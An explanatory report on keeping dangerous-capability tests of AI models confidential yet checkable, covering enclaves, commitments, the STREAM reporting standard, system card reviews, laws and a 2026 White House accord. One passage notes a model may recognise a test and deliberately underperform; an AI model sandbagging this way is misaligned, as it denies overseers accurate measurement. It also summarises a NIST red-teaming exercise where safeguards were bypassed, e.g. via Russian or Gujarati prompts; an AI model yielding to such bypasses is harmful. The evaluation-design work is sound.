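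These proofs don't yet let both sides keep their secrets. Bucknall and colleagues found that two proposals for proving test results this way both let the model's owner see the whole test. According to Schnabl and colleagues, the proofs are also orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on proving that a host had kept no record of an evaluator's questions. Such a proof is hard to imagine for an ordinary computer, because its owner can copy a file without affecting any other calculation.

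Researchers are also exploring other ways to check a result, such as having someone else repeat the calculation. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these methods at a meeting in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

### Matching the design to the secret

An evaluator can use different designs for different parts of a test. It could publish the threshold, commit to the questions, send the harmless ones through the developer's ordinary service, and run the hazardous ones only in an enclave or a government laboratory. The table includes ordinary access for comparison.

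| Design | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | Whom the parties must trust | How far anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access through the developer's service | The weights, from the evaluator; the answer key, if the evaluator does the marking | The questions, to the developer | The developer, not to keep the questions | Common practice |
| Hashmark | The answer key, from the public, attackers and the developer | The questions, to everyone; the answers, to anyone who guesses well | The developer, to report its score honestly | Proposal |
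| Trusted party, such as a government laboratory | The questions, answer key and scoring rule, from the developer and the public; the weights, from other evaluators | Both sides' secrets, to the trusted party | The trusted party's staff and security | The NNSA's tests of Claude; NIST's programme for ordinary subjects |
| Secure enclave | The questions, answer key and scoring rule, from the developer; the weights, from the evaluator | Both sides' secrets, to anyone who can break the enclave | The hardware maker | Google DeepMind's pilot with a smaller model |
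| Commitment | Any layer, from everyone, until the evaluator reveals it; also prevents later changes | Nothing by itself | The evaluator, to choose good criteria and use them | Published hashes in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | The weights, from everyone | The questions, to the developer | The mathematics and the software | Research, with high computing costs |

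None of these designs hides the test from the model, which has to read a question to answer it. An enclave can erase its own memory after the test to keep the questions out of the next model's training data. But the model may still recognise the test from its form and deliberately underperform, and an evaluator that receives only the final score can't check the responses for signs of this.

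## Publishing enough for outsiders to check the result

An enclave or a commitment can help show that an evaluator ran the test it promised. Outsiders also want to know whether the test was any good, but most will never see the questions, so they have to judge it from what the evaluator publishes.

### What a reader needs

If the hotel-safe evaluator announces only that a new chatbot scored 64 against a threshold of 60, hotels can't tell whether a locksmith would have scored 50 or 95, or whether the chatbot's safeguards were on during the test. The table shows what the evaluator could add without revealing a hazardous question or answer.

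| Information | Invented entry for the hotel-safe test | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk addressed | A beginner with a phone opens a room safe within an hour | Which dangers the test leaves out, such as picking door locks |
| Writing and checking | Five locksmiths wrote the questions; two others answered them without the key, and the evaluator dropped the six they disputed | How likely the key is to contain mistakes |
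| Sample question | "[Part removed] has worn down. Explain how this affects the bolt." About average difficulty | What kind of knowledge earns a point |
| Human scores | Locksmiths averaged 71, beginners 22 | What a score of 64 means |
| Elicitation | Safeguards off, internet on, two staff working on prompts for three weeks | Whether the chatbot could have done better |
| Threshold | 60, fixed before the test, because chatbots scoring about 70 helped most beginners succeed | Whether the evaluator chose it to suit the result |
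| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval of 55 to 73 | Whether similar questions might have led to another decision |

If the 100 questions are a random sample of those the evaluator could have asked, the standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36/100), or 4.8 percentage points, and the confidence interval extends about twice that far on each side of the score. The interval includes the threshold of 60, so the same chatbot could easily have scored below it on another set of questions.

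An evaluator that hides the threshold should explain why and say when it will reveal the number. In the meantime, it can publish a commitment to the number.

### STREAM, a standard for reports

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025) propose a detailed reporting standard for question-based tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and non-profits. The standard applies to model reports, which developers publish with new models and often call system cards.

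STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the construction and marking of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the comparison with humans, and the interpretation of the results. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, so at most 23 apply to a typical test.

Each criterion has a minimum and a stricter version for full credit. To meet the minimum on thresholds, a developer must state whether a score would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability. For full credit, it must also give the score ranges, justify them, and state whether it chose them before or after the test. Other criteria cover details a developer might prefer to leave out, including how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether anyone disagreed about them.

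The standard gives an invented example of how elicitation affects a score. A model averages 47% under ordinary conditions and 53% with extra software to guide it. It reaches 64% when it also gets more time and the tester keeps the best of five attempts. If the threshold were 60%, only the last method would put the model above it.

A developer can withhold sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and the model report includes that party's statement about them. The developer can also black out parts of the sample question. The example in STREAM hides the pathogen, the gene and the laboratory steps, but shows what kind of protocol the question asks for and that the question is close to average difficulty.

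McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A developer could earn full marks by carefully describing a bad test, and readers would have enough information to see that it was bad. STREAM's first version doesn't fully cover trials with human volunteers, so in the hotel-safe evaluation it would apply to the 100 questions but not to the bench trials.

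### Three system cards from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti marked three system cards from spring 2025 against STREAM, a standard all three researchers had helped write. Usually two of them marked each test separately before the group settled disagreements, and they invited the companies to object before publication.

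The reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro were chosen because they were among the most detailed at the time. Even so, the best-reported test in the Opus 4 report at least partly met only 11 of 23 criteria. The best in the o3 report met 11 of 20, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports.

The table compares the Opus 4 system card, from May 2025, with the list above, using details that Reed and colleagues give.

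| Information | What the Opus 4 system card gave |
|---|---|
| Risk addressed | For a private set of 33 questions, only a general description: knowledge of biological weapons and of specific steps in making them |
| Sample question | None |
| Human scores | Included for a test of virology troubleshooting |
| Elicitation | No full description |
| Threshold | One for each test, but no clear statement of how different results would have combined to change the conclusion |
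| Uncertainty | No labelled confidence interval for the virology test |

The private set shows why these details matter. Readers couldn't tell whether its 33 questions asked for simple facts or multi-step plans. With so few questions, a score near 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about ±17 percentage points.

OpenAI's report shows how a small choice of method can hide progress. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one right answer from a list, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's makers later ran a harder version, in which the model has to pick every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Outsiders could find this difference because OpenAI was not the only one with the test. Otherwise, readers would have had to infer from OpenAI's description that scores on the easier version might have reached their limit.

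The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini did better than the experts on three of the six tests and about as well on the others. The virology comparison is uneven because the experts had taken the harder version of the test.

Three reports can't represent the whole industry, and newer ones may be better. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Some government reports are still brief, though. In its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI wrote two sentences about its private biology test, which would meet few of these criteria.

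### A public specification with private questions

An evaluator can publish everything about a test except the questions and answers. China has done this in standards that deal mainly with illegal or objectionable content, such as discrimination and calls to overthrow the state, rather than with dangerous capabilities. In February 2024, the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards issued TC260-003, a set of safety requirements for generative AI services offered to the public. A national standard with the same general design, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

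TC260-003 lists 31 risks and requires each company to have at least 2,000 test questions that cover them. The company tests its service on at least 1,000 of these, drawn at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. The rules are public, but companies don't have to publish their questions.

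Outsiders can therefore criticise the pass mark without seeing the questions. They can point out, for example, that a service could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, which would be far too many if each one helped someone make a pathogen. But they can't tell whether a company wrote easy questions, so a dangerous-capability test with this design needs an independent evaluator to write them, or at least check them.

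### Full access for a few reviewers

A few reviewers can read the whole test and publish their opinion of it. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that developers share sensitive tests privately with other developers, the government and outside evaluators. Developers could also publish a small, partly random selection of the questions, along with records of the model's answers.

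The selection should be random because an evaluator that picks its own sample will pick good questions. Suppose ten of the 100 hotel-safe reference answers are wrong. If a reviewer checks five at random, the chance of finding a wrong one is only 42%. With 20, it is 90%. The evaluator should commit to the whole set before the reviewer names the question numbers, so that it can't fix the chosen questions before handing them over.

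Reviewers need the chatbot's responses as well as the questions, so they can tell refusals from wrong answers. They should say in their published statement what they read, how long they had, who paid them and what they asked for but didn't get.

Each reviewer slightly increases the risk of a leak, but that risk is worth taking to find errors in an answer key that nobody else can check.

Agreeing on who should be a reviewer is harder. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials distrusted many outside evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". A panel chosen by several organisations that disagree with one another would be more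 widely trusted than one chosen by the developer or a single government office.

### Release once a set is retired

If the evaluator publishes harmless questions after their last use, anyone can check them for mistakes. It should set the date or conditions for publication in advance, as was done for GSM1k, because otherwise it could easily avoid criticism by delaying.

Readers may still be unable to check the decision. Suppose the evaluator publishes 90 of the 100 hotel-safe questions and withholds ten that mention the lock's weak point. If the chatbot got 58 of the 90 right, readers can work out that its total was between 58 and 68, but not whether it reached the threshold of 60. For that, they have to trust the evaluator or a reviewer who has seen the other ten. Outsiders can eventually check more of a test's result if fewer of its questions are hazardous.

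Publication also comes too late to change the original decision. If a question set stays in use for three years, the first chatbots tested on it may be off the market before anyone finds a mistake. An evaluator that replaces its harmless questions once or twice a year can publish them sooner.

### What the law requires

The main rules in California, Illinois and the European Union differ in how much the public gets to see.

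| Rule | What the public gets | What can stay private | Who else gets information |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments and results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Trade secrets, and details that need protection for cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The state's emergency office, which gets confidential summaries about internal use |
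| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Summaries of the developer's safety framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A summary and a redacted version of a yearly audit | The redacted parts | The auditor, the state's emergency agency and its attorney general |

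The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, but only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must do so by the time they release the model, and can use a system card. The summaries can be short, and the law doesn't specifically require details such as human scores or a sample question.

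A developer that redacts something must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. It has to give this explanation only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so it could argue that even the reason is sensitive. The hotel-safe developer might write "we removed four answers that would help a thief" or just "removed for security". Readers learn much more from the first explanation, and a reviewer can check it against the unredacted document.

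The law expressly protects the developer's own trade secrets but doesn't mention an outside evaluator's. Martinez notes in a law review article that developers often use other companies' confidential material under non-disclosure agreements, and that the right to redact covers only published documents. An evaluator should therefore specify in its contract what the developer can publish or pass on about the test.

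An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publicly disclose assessments of models they use internally. Amendments removed that requirement, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The state gets summaries of those assessments in confidence.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. Officials must protect any confidential information they receive under the Act, including trade secrets. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025. Those that sign it send a detailed model report to the AI Office and publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office can therefore see much more than the public, but outside scientists still have to rely on the summary, if there is one, or on the AI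 Office to find any mistakes.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent yearly audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 for developers with revenue above $500 million, and fines for breaking the law can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). According to the software reseller Carahsoft, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and redacted report must be published within 30 days.

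The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own published safety framework. If the hotel-safe developer promised to use 100 questions and a threshold of 60, the auditor can confirm that it did both, even if ten of the reference answers were wrong. Someone would have to examine the test itself to find those errors, so developers should promise in the framework to have their questions independently reviewed. The auditor would then have to check that the review took place.

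### The auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety that has no legal force. Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive their reports.

CNA (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire their outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord.

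Under the accord, auditors are to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Even a badly designed test can operate as intended. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so the audits may be hard to compare.

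None of the four commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. A company that wanted outsiders to trust its confidential tests could ask the auditor to read the questions and responses, then publish the auditor's statement in the system card. Under STREAM, the statement could count as the independent one a developer needs when it withholds details.

### When secrecy hides embarrassment

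Critics object that "security" is a convenient excuse for hiding bad results, mistakes or favouritism. Critics of the unpublished US framework, for example, warn that the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

An earlier US study shows that results can also go unpublished for other reasons. In October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation, ran a two-day exercise in Arlington, Virginia, in which about 40 researchers looked for ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. They found 139 new methods, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, a summary of reporting by WIRED. For instance, Meta's Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian or Gujarati.

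NIST never published the finished report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED the report was withheld to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and a former NIST employee said releasing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The study tested safeguards rather than dangerous capabilities, and The Decoder's account doesn't mention an official claim that security was the reason. If the sources are right, the case is evidence of political pressure, but not of a false security claim.

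Some of the 139 methods may have been too risky to print before the companies had addressed them. That wouldn't have justified withholding the whole report. The press account gives the number of methods, the systems and a few examples without explaining how to repeat most of them, and NIST could have published at least as much.

Selective publication can also make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose the hotel-safe developer tests its chatbot on five equally hard sets of 100 questions and reports only the lowest score. A chatbot whose true score is 64 will typically score a few points above or below that on each set, and the lowest of the five will average about 58. The developer could publish an accurate score below the threshold of 60 by leaving out the other four.

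*Evaluation Cards*, the proposed reporting format, would deal with this by having evaluators disclose whether they tested earlier versions without reporting the results, who received the results and when, and what legal or strategic limits affected publication. The project also keeps public records of what developers leave out. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* explains that the project treats a missing detail as a claim the developer chose not to make, not an error. Customers and journalists can then ask the developer about a specific omission, though the omission doesn't prove that the developer is hiding something.

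An evaluator can make its secrecy easier to trust by announcing each test before it starts and giving a date by which it will publish a summary, whatever the result. Outsiders will then know if a summary is missing. For each detail it leaves out, the evaluator should name the kind of harm that publication could cause and set a date to reconsider. A reviewer who doesn't report to the people responsible for the test should compare those reasons with the withheld details and be free to say publicly if they don't match.
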